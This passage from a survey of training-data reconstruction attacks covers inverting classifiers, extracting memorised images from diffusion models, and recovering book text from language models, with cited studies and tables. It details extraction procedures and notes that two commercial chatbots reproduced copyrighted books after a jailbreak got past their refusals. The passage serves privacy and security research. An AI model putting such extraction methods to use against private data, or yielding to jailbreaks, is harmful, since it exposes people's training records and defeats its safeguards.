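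The attack can recover only records on the margin, and it gets harder as the training set grows. Haim and colleagues tested it on small, fully connected networks that had unusually small starting weights in the first layer and were trained for a million passes over the data. They also ran the attack 100 times with different settings and used the real training images to pick out the best results. An attacker would have to separate those from the noise without the originals. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other training objectives, but only on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. In the benchmark of Wen and colleagues, it reached only about 10 decibels against the VGG16 face classifier and covered at most 3.2% of the training images when matched by PSNR.

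### Why the weights may not identify the data

Different datasets can produce the same model. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, gives the example of a straight line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). The result is f(x) = x, which is also the line through (1, 1) and (2, 2), so nobody could tell from the line alone which pair produced it.

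Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that the equation behind Haim and colleagues' attack has a similar problem. In a two-layer network, a record's contribution to the equation changes linearly with the record, as long as the same neurons stay active. An attacker can therefore split one record into two without changing their total contribution. For example, a record at (1, 0) with coefficient 2 contributes as much as records at (1, 1) and (1, −1) with coefficient 1 each, because 2 × (1, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1). An attacker can likewise merge two real records into a weighted average of them.

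Their main theorem covers two-layer networks that satisfy the equation exactly and whose training records don't span the whole input space. For any distance r, however large, another set of records also satisfies the equation exactly, with every record farther than r from all the real ones. In MNIST, for example, a corner pixel that is black, with value 0, in every training image has no effect on the trained network. The attacker could replace each image with two copies, one with 1,000 in that corner and one with −1,000, and the equation would still hold.

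Refael and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether a search would actually end at a false solution. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and started the attack from candidates at various distances. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, but the recovered points were farther from the real ones when the starting distance was wrong. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after adding a constant to every pixel. With a shift of 0.5 the attack recovered vague traces of a few images, and with a shift of 5 it failed. Many of the results looked like averages of several training images, as expected from the merging argument.

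These results apply to an attacker without prior knowledge. Someone attacking an image classifier normally knows the range of pixel values, and Haim and colleagues used that knowledge. Refael and colleagues also conclude that longer training makes the attack less reliable because it leaves more room for false solutions, whereas Haim and colleagues got better images from longer training. Both findings can be true if knowledge of the pixel range steers the search away from the false solutions. Refael and colleagues suggest adding a secret shift to the training data as a defence, but acknowledge that an attacker might be able to work out the shift from the model.

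### Are the attacks less worrying than reported?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that the literature overstates the danger of privacy attacks under real conditions, partly because an attacker can't verify a reconstruction. Researchers compare their results with the true records, but a real attacker doesn't have those. A plausible image may never have been in the training set. The attacker could run a membership inference test on it, but Domingo-Ferrer considers such tests weak too. In a review of many membership attacks, none was both reliable and practical to run against a model that was accurate and not overfitted (fitted so closely to its training data that it does badly on new data).

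Domingo-Ferrer also argues that membership inference rarely gives a definite answer about a person. Suppose an attacker finds that a record with a neighbour's age, job and postcode was in the training data. Unless the data covered the whole population, the record could belong to someone else with the same details, so the neighbour can plausibly deny being included. If the data covered everyone, the attacker learns nothing new from membership. The attacker could still learn the neighbour's income or diagnosis, but only if all the matching records list the same one.

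This argument demands more certainty than an attacker needs to do harm. An insurer that thought a diagnosis 90% likely might act on it. The argument is also weakest for unusual people, because few others share their details. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that outliers are easier to detect and more sensitive than common records, and suggests that studies which plant random strings in the training data therefore overstate the risk. That is a fair criticism of using such studies to estimate the average risk, but the average can hide serious harm. If an attack on 10,000 patient records exposed ten patients with a rare disease, it would have recovered only 0.1% of the records.

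There is also a theoretical reason to expect rare records to leak. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) cites a 2020 result by Vitaly Feldman showing that when data contain many rare cases, a model must memorise some individual labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. Repeated records may instead be exposed because each copy contributes to the gradient, so a record that appears 100 times has far more influence on training than one that appears once.

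### From membership inference to reconstruction

Levi and Dagan proved that an attacker who designs the data distribution can turn a sufficiently accurate membership test into a reconstruction attack. The attacker lists N = n²/δ candidate records, where n is the size of the training set and δ is a small allowed probability of failure. The training set is a random sample from this list. After training, the attacker applies the membership test to every candidate and keeps those that pass.

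The test must identify at least a fraction q of the training records on average, with a false-positive rate of order δ²/n². Then, for any learning algorithm, the attack outputs only real training records, except with probability of order δ, and recovers an expected number proportional to qn.

The false-positive condition is very strict. With 1,000 training records and δ = 0.01, the list has 100 million candidates. Ignoring constant factors, the test can wrongly accept at most one non-member in ten billion. A test that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 would produce about 100,000 false records, far more than the 1,000 real ones. Domingo-Ferrer had also considered reconstruction by repeated membership tests and thought it practical only for tables with few possible values.

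Levi and Dagan also found a case in which the attacker doesn't need to test every possible record. They divide the possible records into a manageable number of categories, each with an enormous number of members, so that the attacker can work out one candidate per category from the trained model and test only those. For estimating the average of a set of vectors, a standard problem in convex optimisation, they proved that for every learner that is accurate on all distributions, there is at least one distribution on which the attack recovers a constant fraction of the training records in polynomial time.

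The theorem is a worst-case result and doesn't show that any particular model leaks its data. The attacker chooses the distribution to suit the learner and knows the distribution's parameters, although Levi and Dagan show that access to samples can replace that knowledge. The number of features per record must grow roughly as the eighth power of the number of records, so 100 records require about 10¹⁶ features, ignoring constants and logarithms. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for neural networks, whose training is not a convex problem.

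## Can training images be recovered from an image generator?

An unconditional image generator takes only random noise as input and turns it into a picture, so an attacker has no class score to maximise. Conditional generators accept a label or a text prompt, but developers build them to produce a convincing face for anyone who asks for one.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, use Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator, to illustrate the difficulty. When they prompted it for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a recognisable likeness that was not close to any photograph in the training data. Recovering such a face from a classifier would count as a successful attack by the usual measure. With a generator, the attacker still has to work out which outputs are memorised and which are new. This problem concerns the finished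 generator, not the gradients that clients may share while training one.

### Extraction from Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. Each training step mixes a training image x with random noise ε, and the network f learns to predict the noise:

x′ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

loss = ‖ε − f(x′, t)‖²

The number t sets the amount of noise, and aₜ falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture, even for the same prompt. Nasr and colleagues looked for prompts that kept giving the same one:

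1. They searched the 160 million training images for near-duplicates, using CLIP, a network that converts similar images into similar lists of numbers. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. They generated 500 images from each caption, or 175 million in all.
3. They compared the 500 images for each caption in pairs. They cut each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching tiles, so that a shared grey background would not count as a match.
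4. They flagged a caption if at least 10 of its images were nearly identical to one another.
5. They compared the flagged images with the training set.

The fifth step only measures the attack's success. An attacker needs the captions but can carry out steps 2 to 4 without seeing any training image.

The attack recovered 94 training images to within a distance of 0.15, where distance is the root-mean-square difference between pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Visual inspection brought the total to 109. A distance of 0.15 corresponds to a PSNR of about 16.5 decibels, but the closest copies were much better. The attack recovered a portrait of the preacher Ann Graham Lotz to a distance of 0.031, or about 30 decibels. The five attacks on a face classifier compared earlier averaged 9 to 14 decibels. Of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person.

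These results partly answer Domingo-Ferrer's objection that an attacker can't verify a reconstruction. An attacker working alone can gather evidence by checking whether different random starting points produce the same image. When Nasr and colleagues ranked the flagged images by how closely the copies agreed, they could pick out 50 memorised images with no false positives.

However, the 109 images came from 350,000 captions, a success rate of about 0.03%, and those captions belonged to the images most likely to leak. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. Nasr and colleagues also tried to extract the 10,000 training images least like the others and recovered none.

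Google's Imagen, a larger text-to-image model, leaked more than Stable Diffusion. The same method recovered 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images, but that rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's because the test covered only the top of the duplication ranking. The test on unusual images is better evidence. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 that Nasr and colleagues tried, and each appeared only once in its training data. They attribute Imagen's greater leakage to its larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset.

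### Small diffusion models and GANs

Nasr and colleagues also trained 16 unconditional diffusion models, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and generated about a million images in total. With no captions to start from, they compared every output with the training set. A fixed distance threshold mostly picked out blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble many training images at once. They therefore used a relative measure:

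ratio = (distance to the nearest training image) / (0.5 × average distance to the 50 nearest)

A low ratio means an output is much closer to one training image than to its other neighbours. By this measure, the models reproduced 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of the dataset. Nasr and colleagues call this a check on memorisation rather than an attack, because an outsider would not have the training set to search.

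An attacker who has part of an image can do better. In another test, researchers hid the left half of each of 100 images and had a model fill in each one 5,000 times. For each image, they kept the ten versions that scored best on a membership test. These were closer to the hidden original when the image had been in the training data than when it had not.

The next table gives their results for published CIFAR-10 models, each of which generated about a million images. A lower FID is better. DDPM is the standard early design for diffusion models, and GAN stands for generative adversarial network.

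| Model | Type | Training images reproduced | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

The better diffusion model reproduced twice as many training images as StyleGAN-ADA at the same FID. Nasr and colleagues point out that a GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's gradients and never receives a training image, whereas a diffusion model learns by restoring training images. They also conclude that better generators memorise more, although the trend among the GANs is loose. DiffBigGAN makes much better images than E2GAN but reproduced fewer training images.

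Diffusion models and GANs tend to memorise the same images. The 16 diffusion models reproduced 1,280 images and a StyleGAN reproduced 361, and 244 images were in both sets. Only about 10 would have overlapped by chance, so something about these images makes them easy for both kinds of model to memorise.

"GAN inversion" usually means finding the latent vector z for which a generator's output G(z) comes closest to a given image, often so that someone can edit the image by changing z. Despite its name, it is not a privacy attack in itself, because the person doing it already has the image and isn't trying to learn what the generator was trained on. However, an unusually close match might be a hint that the image was in the training data.

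### Supplying an artificial condition

The attack closest to classifier inversion adds a class score to an unconditional generator, which has none. *SIDE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, which assumes white-box access. The attacker generates a large set of images, uses a separate, pre-trained network to sort them into clusters of similar pictures, and discards the loosest clusters. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict an image's cluster number, even when the image is noisy. This classifier is used to steer the denoising steps towards a randomly chosen cluster. For a large model such as Stable Diffusion, the attacker instead trains a small set of extra weights that let the generator take a cluster number as input.

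The steering follows from Bayes' rule:

∇ log p(x|c) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(c|x)

These are the gradients of the same two terms as in the objective for inverting a classifier, but they come from opposite sources. When inverting a classifier, the attacker gets the class score from the target model and adds a generator to keep the image plausible. In SIDE, the target model is the generator, so the attacker has to supply the score. This score is less informative than a class score because a cluster is only a group of similar outputs, so the attacker can't use it to name a person.

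Chen and colleagues expected memorised images to lie in dense clusters, so steering the generator towards a cluster should produce more of them. The table shows the share of generated images that closely matched a training image. The LAION-5B row gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on that collection of web images.

| Training data | Images generated | No steering | Ordinary classifier | SIDE |
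|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.51% | 1.62% | 2.61% |
| CelebA-HQ-FI | 51,200 | 0.044% | 0.090% | 0.141% |
| CelebA-25000 | 50,000 | 0% | 0.010% | 0.030% |
| CelebA | 5,120 | 0% | 0% | 0.023% |
| ImageNet | 2,560 | 0% | 0% | 0.039% |
| LAION-5B | 512,000 | 0% | 0.096% | 0.131% |

SIDE had the highest rate on every dataset, but the percentages for ImageNet and the full CelebA set each represent only about one image. For Stable Diffusion, roughly 670 outputs matched training images, but they were copies of only about 30 different ones.

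Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why conditioning increases memorisation. They prove that a model that perfectly matches one labelled subset of the data is at least as close to that subset as a model of the whole dataset is. The result holds in the limit of infinitely many training images, where a model can be close to the subset without copying any particular image. The experiments are better evidence that the attack works than the theorem is.

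*MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a membership inference test on the target model to steer generation towards training images, which matter most to an attacker. The attacker has the network predict the noise in an image, adds that predicted noise to the image, and has the network predict the noise again. The two predictions tend to agree more closely for training images than for others.

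At first, this attack had the same problem as early inversion attacks on deep classifiers. It produced images that passed the membership test but had poor detail and matched nothing in the training set. Mei and colleagues then averaged the signal over four randomly altered versions of each image, much as Struppek and colleagues had used random crops against face classifiers. This raised the number of distinct CIFAR-10 images recovered from 18 to 141, out of 131,072 generated. Ordinary sampling from the same model recovered 55, and SIDE recovered 96 when Mei and colleagues ran it.

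One study used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 250,000 images from the captions of 500 heavily duplicated pictures. Its attack recovered 27 training images, compared with 7 for ordinary sampling.

The CIFAR-10 result depends heavily on the strength of the steering. The attack recovered 141 images at a strength of 70, but only 70 images at a strength of 60 and 58 at a strength of 80. Mei and colleagues could see which setting worked best because they had the training set, but a real attacker would have to guess. A version that estimates gradients from queries alone still recovered 118 images, but it needs the membership signal for images that the attacker has altered, and an ordinary image-generation service returns only finished pictures.

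### Finding memorised images by repeated denoising

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) describes an attack that uses neither captions nor a classifier. The attacker adds a controlled amount of noise to an image, has the model remove it, and repeats this on the result for 10,000 cycles. Most images keep changing, but occasionally the process settles on one picture and returns to it for hundreds or thousands of cycles. The attacker treats that picture as a possible memorised image.

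The amount of noise determines which images appear. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, very low levels led to blank images or simple patterns, and moderate levels led to company logos and placeholder images from shopping sites. Higher levels recovered product photographs and the furnished rooms that online shops use as backdrops for the pictures they sell. One room with a yellow chair persisted for more than 2,000 cycles.

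The method also helps distinguish a memorised picture from a typical one. Sharma and Martiniani started the process with a prompt, waited for the image to settle, and then removed the prompt. With "Ann Graham Lotz", the known memorised portrait remained for another 1,000 cycles in four runs out of five. With "Abbey Road album cover", the model settled on an image that resembled the Beatles cover without reproducing it, and the image drifted away within a few cycles.

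All their experiments took less than 1,000 hours on a single graphics processor. But they don't give a total for recovered images that could be compared with other attacks. They also confirmed the Stable Diffusion matches by reverse image search rather than by checking the training set, although an earlier study had traced two of the room scenes to duplicated training images. The attacker must be able to add noise to an image and restart the denoising partway through, which requires more control than a prompt box gives.

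### When a generator starts to memorise

A diffusion model that minimised its training loss perfectly would only produce copies of its training images. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with classifiers, which can fit every training label and still do well on new images. Researchers therefore need to explain why large generators produce so much that is new.

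Whether training images can be recovered depends largely on how long the generator was trained. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces from CelebA and checked for copies as training went on. In a network with 4 million weights, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset, while copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image. A network trained on 1,024 faces would therefore make good images without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and one trained on 8,192 faces would do so until about 2.5 million.

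Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before copying grows in proportion to the dataset, even when the networks see each image equally often. They used the whole dataset in every step, so all the networks had seen each image the same number of times after the same number of steps. Their explanation is that copying requires the network to learn a very irregular function, with abrupt changes around each training image, and that networks learn smooth functions first.

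Larger networks start copying sooner. Doubling the width roughly halved both the time to good images and the time to the first copies. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), the widest network had memorised more than 95% of its data after 4,000 passes, while the narrowest had memorised barely 10% after 100,000. Larger models also kept memorising up to larger dataset sizes in tests on CIFAR-10 and photographs of churches, described in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that, for a model of fixed size, the share of its training data that it memorises drops quickly from nearly all to nearly none as the dataset grows.

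Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big models rarely memorise because, with so much data, developers stop training long before copying would set in. In their own experiments on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, larger datasets delayed copying. This explains a model's typical behaviour, but privacy can depend on the exceptions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model memorises only some of its training data, and that extraction doesn't necessarily find everything it has memorised. The 109 images extracted from Stable Diffusion are therefore a minimum.

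Duplication explains many of the exceptions. A duplicated image takes up a larger share of the dataset, unlike the repetition that Bonnaire and colleagues ruled out, in which extra passes repeat every image equally. Removing duplicates reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. When Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and retrained, the number of reproduced images fell from 1,280 to 986. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) found that systems trained on deduplicated data still produced largely intact copies.

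The evidence on which other images are at risk is mixed. The 2026 paper on prototypical examples found that diffusion models memorise typical images first, whereas Nasr and colleagues found that the images easiest to identify by membership inference looked very different from the rest of the dataset. Both findings can be true, because a model may predict the noise in an unusual training image well enough to reveal that it was used in training, yet almost never generate that image. An unusual photograph may therefore be exposed to a membership test but fairly safe from extraction.

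### Personalised models and video

Small datasets are common in practice because people fine-tune public generators on a few pictures of one person or in one artist's style, then share the resulting weights online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack on such models in which the attacker has both the original and the fine-tuned weights, and uses the difference between them to steer generation towards the added pictures. The attacker can also recover parts of the captions used for fine-tuning, often including the artist's name. Extraction worked less well with the recovered captions than with the real ones, but much better than with no captions.

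The 2026 attacks on large image generators used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022. Their counts of recovered images may not hold for newer generators, which differ in size, training data and filtering.

*VidLeaks* (2026) describes a membership inference attack on text-to-video models. The attacker takes a known video, generates another from its caption and compares the two. The attack concentrates on key frames, because most frames are redundant and comparing all of them hides the weak signs of memorisation. It also measures how stable the motion is. Like other membership tests, it doesn't recover any unseen footage.

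## Can training text be recovered from a language model?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. It can leak training data more directly than a classifier because its ordinary output is the same kind of text it was trained on, so an attacker doesn't have to search for an input that raises a class score. If training has made a passage probable enough, someone who types the words before it may get the rest.

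Passages normally become improbable quickly as they get longer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that assigns each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 90%. The whole passage has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A 100-token passage with the same probability per token has a probability of about 0.0027%. Original prose is rarely that predictable, so when a long passage has a high probability, the model has usually memorised it.

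### Verbatim, discoverable and probabilistic extraction

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where that text reappears in the model's outputs. A model can store a passage that no known prompt makes it output, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the passage is absent from the weights.

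Verbatim extraction means that the model's output matches the training text exactly. The usual test, called discoverable extraction, uses 100 tokens of known training text. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and has it continue with the most probable token at every step. The test succeeds if the continuation matches the other 50 tokens (the suffix).

Chatbots usually choose each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Probabilistic extraction allows for this by measuring the probability p of the exact suffix:

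p = P(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × P(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × P(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

Here z₁ to z₁₀₀ are the tokens of the training passage. A researcher who has both the passage and the weights can compute p in a single pass, without generating anything. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, give the chance that the suffix appears at least once in n attempts as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

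A passage with p = 0.001 appears once on average in 1,000 attempts, but the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

Discoverable extraction, the standard test, can miss passages that a model often reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Meta's Llama 1 13B. The exact suffix had a probability of 14.3%, so the model would produce it about once in every seven attempts. The test recorded a failure because the most probable continuation differed slightly from the book. Including two of the near-identical continuations raised the combined probability to 35.8%.

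Adding up the probabilities of all near-identical versions of a passage is hard because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion versions with at most two substituted tokens. Estimating a probability of 0.001 reliably by random sampling takes about 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which extends several likely continuations in parallel and discards the weakest at each step. This gives a lower limit on the total probability and takes about as much computation as 20 samples. Including near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, from 1.42% to 2.57%.

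### When a match is evidence of memorisation

A language model can produce text that was not in its training data. It may give a short phrase high probability because the phrase is common English, and a chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will copy it exactly whether or not it was trained on that sentence. Researchers therefore need to know how often an extraction procedure also succeeds on text the model has never seen.

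In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. When the model had to complete a 10-token suffix, it did so exactly for 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the false positives all came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

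Their test ranks a suspected training passage among N passages that the model has not seen:

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

A small value means that hardly any unseen passage is as probable as the suspected one. With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest possible value is about 0.02%. The guarantee depends on the suspected and unseen passages being alike in everything except whether the model was trained on them. This comparison is close to the one with a fresh dataset that Cohen and colleagues proposed for reconstruction in general.

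The comparison can also show that apparent evidence of memorisation is unreliable. An earlier method searched for a prompt that was shorter than a target sentence and made the model produce it. Success counted as a sign of memorisation. The method worked on a famous saying by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and Cooper and colleagues replicated that result with Llama 2 13B. They then got the same result for a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

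A dispute over fine-tuned models centres on how long a match must be to count as recovered text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on one author's books could reproduce up to 85–90% of another book, which it could have seen only in earlier training. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches of five words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts were detailed plot summaries that sometimes contained phrases from the book. Each book also needed about 100 times its length in generated text, and a five-word match anywhere in that text counted.

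These objections undermine the coverage figure, because the paper has no comparison with unseen books to show how many short matches arise by chance. However, Cooper accepts that the paper's longest copied passages, some of them hundreds of words long, are real extractions. Earlier work had also recovered parts of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore expose text from earlier training, but how much of a typical book it exposes remains unclear.

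### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. The researchers moved a 100-token window along each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability that a model would generate the second half of the window when given the first. They measured coverage, the share of a book's characters that fell inside at least one second half with a probability above a chosen threshold.

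Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3. But it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting suffixes with a probability of at least 0.1%. The table gives coverage at higher thresholds for three models. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of books.

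| Model | Book | Suffix probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

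All three models had Books3 in their training data, so a book's presence in the data does not determine whether it can be recovered. Larger and newer Llama models generally memorised more. Recovery also depends on how much preceding text the attacker supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage by Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

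Two controls support the measurements. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, produced only famous quotations that appear all over the web, such as verses from the King James Bible. When the Llama models were tested on four books published after their training, no suffix came near the 0.1% threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations.

The test supplies a correct prefix for every window, so high coverage doesn't mean that anyone can obtain the whole book. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to regenerate *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the first few words. After that, they fed back only the model's own output, plus chapter headings that their program inserted because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. Using beam search, they produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where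 1 is a perfect match.

That book is an extreme case. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues found evidence in 2026 that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the text. Their threshold for memorisation was the probability of the most probable passage in a later book by the same author. But an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to recover only 12.3% of the book verbatim. Some of the other passages were too improbable for any attacker to extract in practice. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of generating the suffix at least once requires about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second.

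An attacker who doesn't know the training text also faces the verification problem that Domingo-Ferrer raised, because the model may generate hundreds of plausible continuations and the attacker can't tell which one is real. Passages that the model generates in most attempts avoid this problem, as did the memorised images from Stable Diffusion.

### Production models

Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its weights and token probabilities and train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether extraction still works under these conditions. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they gave four commercial models a short opening from a book, asked them to continue it, and kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first required a jailbreak, a prompt altered to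 get past a model's safeguards.

To exclude coincidental matches, the count includes only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appear in the same order as in the book. The table shows one run per model for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest block | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
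| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

The figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and mostly report the best run. GPT-4.1 began to refuse at the end of the first chapter, so the 4.0% is limited evidence of how much it memorized. Even that small share is about 3,200 words.

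Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more than 94% of four books, two of which were still in copyright. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. None of the four models got past the first step on a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended. When the researchers checked again in December 2025, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

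These results show that safeguards on a commercial service can fail to prevent extraction, but they are weaker evidence about private records. The books that leak most are famous, and Cooper and colleagues confirmed that passages memorised by several developers' models were widely duplicated online. A letter or medical note that appears only once in the training data would probably be harder to extract. An attacker would also need some of its text to use as a prefix, and the *Beloved* result suggests that the attack works best for someone who already has much of the document.

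Memorisation also causes problems unrelated to privacy. According to *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OpenAI withdrew SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming ability, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

### Inverting text classifiers and vision-language models

Some language systems do have class scores. For example, a company might train a model to sort customer messages by topic, and an attacker could try to invert it like a face classifier. This is difficult because words are discrete, so the attacker can't adjust them in small steps as they could with pixels.

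Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022), in *Text Revealer*, dealt with this by replacing the image generator with another language model, GPT-2. They first adapted GPT-2 to similar public text, then adjusted its internal activations, which are continuous numbers, so that its output scored higher for the chosen class. They reported recovering private training texts this way. As with generated faces, though, the fluency comes from the attacker's model, so only details specific to the private texts are evidence of a leak.

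A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in text. In *Model Inversion Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) adapted inversion to recover private pictures from these models. The attacker fixes a question and an answer, such as a person's name, then searches an image generator's latent space for a picture that makes the model likely to give that answer. The answer replaces the class label used in inversion attacks on classifiers.

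The main change was to the score, because a classifier gives one score per class, while a name may consist of several tokens, each with its own probability. Nguyen and colleagues found that using the whole answer in each update of the picture worked better than updating it for one token at a time. Tokens also differ in how much they depend on the picture. A language model can often predict the surname that follows a famous first name without using the face, so the surname's gradient carries little information about the face. Giving more weight to tokens that depend on the picture improved the attack further. In a human evaluation, people recognised the target in more than half of the reconstructions.

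This is still classifier-style inversion, and it produces a likeness of a person rather than a copy of a photograph. It works because the question and answer let the attacker specify the target. An attacker who wants to recover an unknown passage from a text model can't specify it this way unless they already know part of it.

### Hidden prompts are not training data

Some researchers use the term "language model inversion" for recovering a hidden prompt. Many services add confidential instructions before the user's message, and users may paste private documents into a conversation. An attacker can infer this text from the model's answers even if it was never in the training data.

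A hidden prompt disappears when the model is restarted with an empty conversation, but a memorised training passage remains in the weights. This difference also affects the choice of remedy, because retraining the model without a document does not protect a copy that a user pastes in later.

### Data used in reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. The first stages train it to predict the next token in existing text, which directly raises the probability the model assigns to that text. In a later reinforcement learning stage, the model receives a prompt, writes its own answers, and gets a reward for each one. This training makes the tokens in highly rewarded answers more probable, but it does not teach the model to write the prompt.

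A common method called GRPO shows how little of the prompt enters the calculation. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where rᵢ is its reward. Suppose that one of four answers is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training then raises the probability of the first answer and lowers the others. If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and the question contributes no reward signal.

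One might therefore expect almost no memorisation of prompts. Pappu, Porter and colleagues tested this in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), using Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a second model, called the reward model, learns from people's ratings which answers deserve high rewards.

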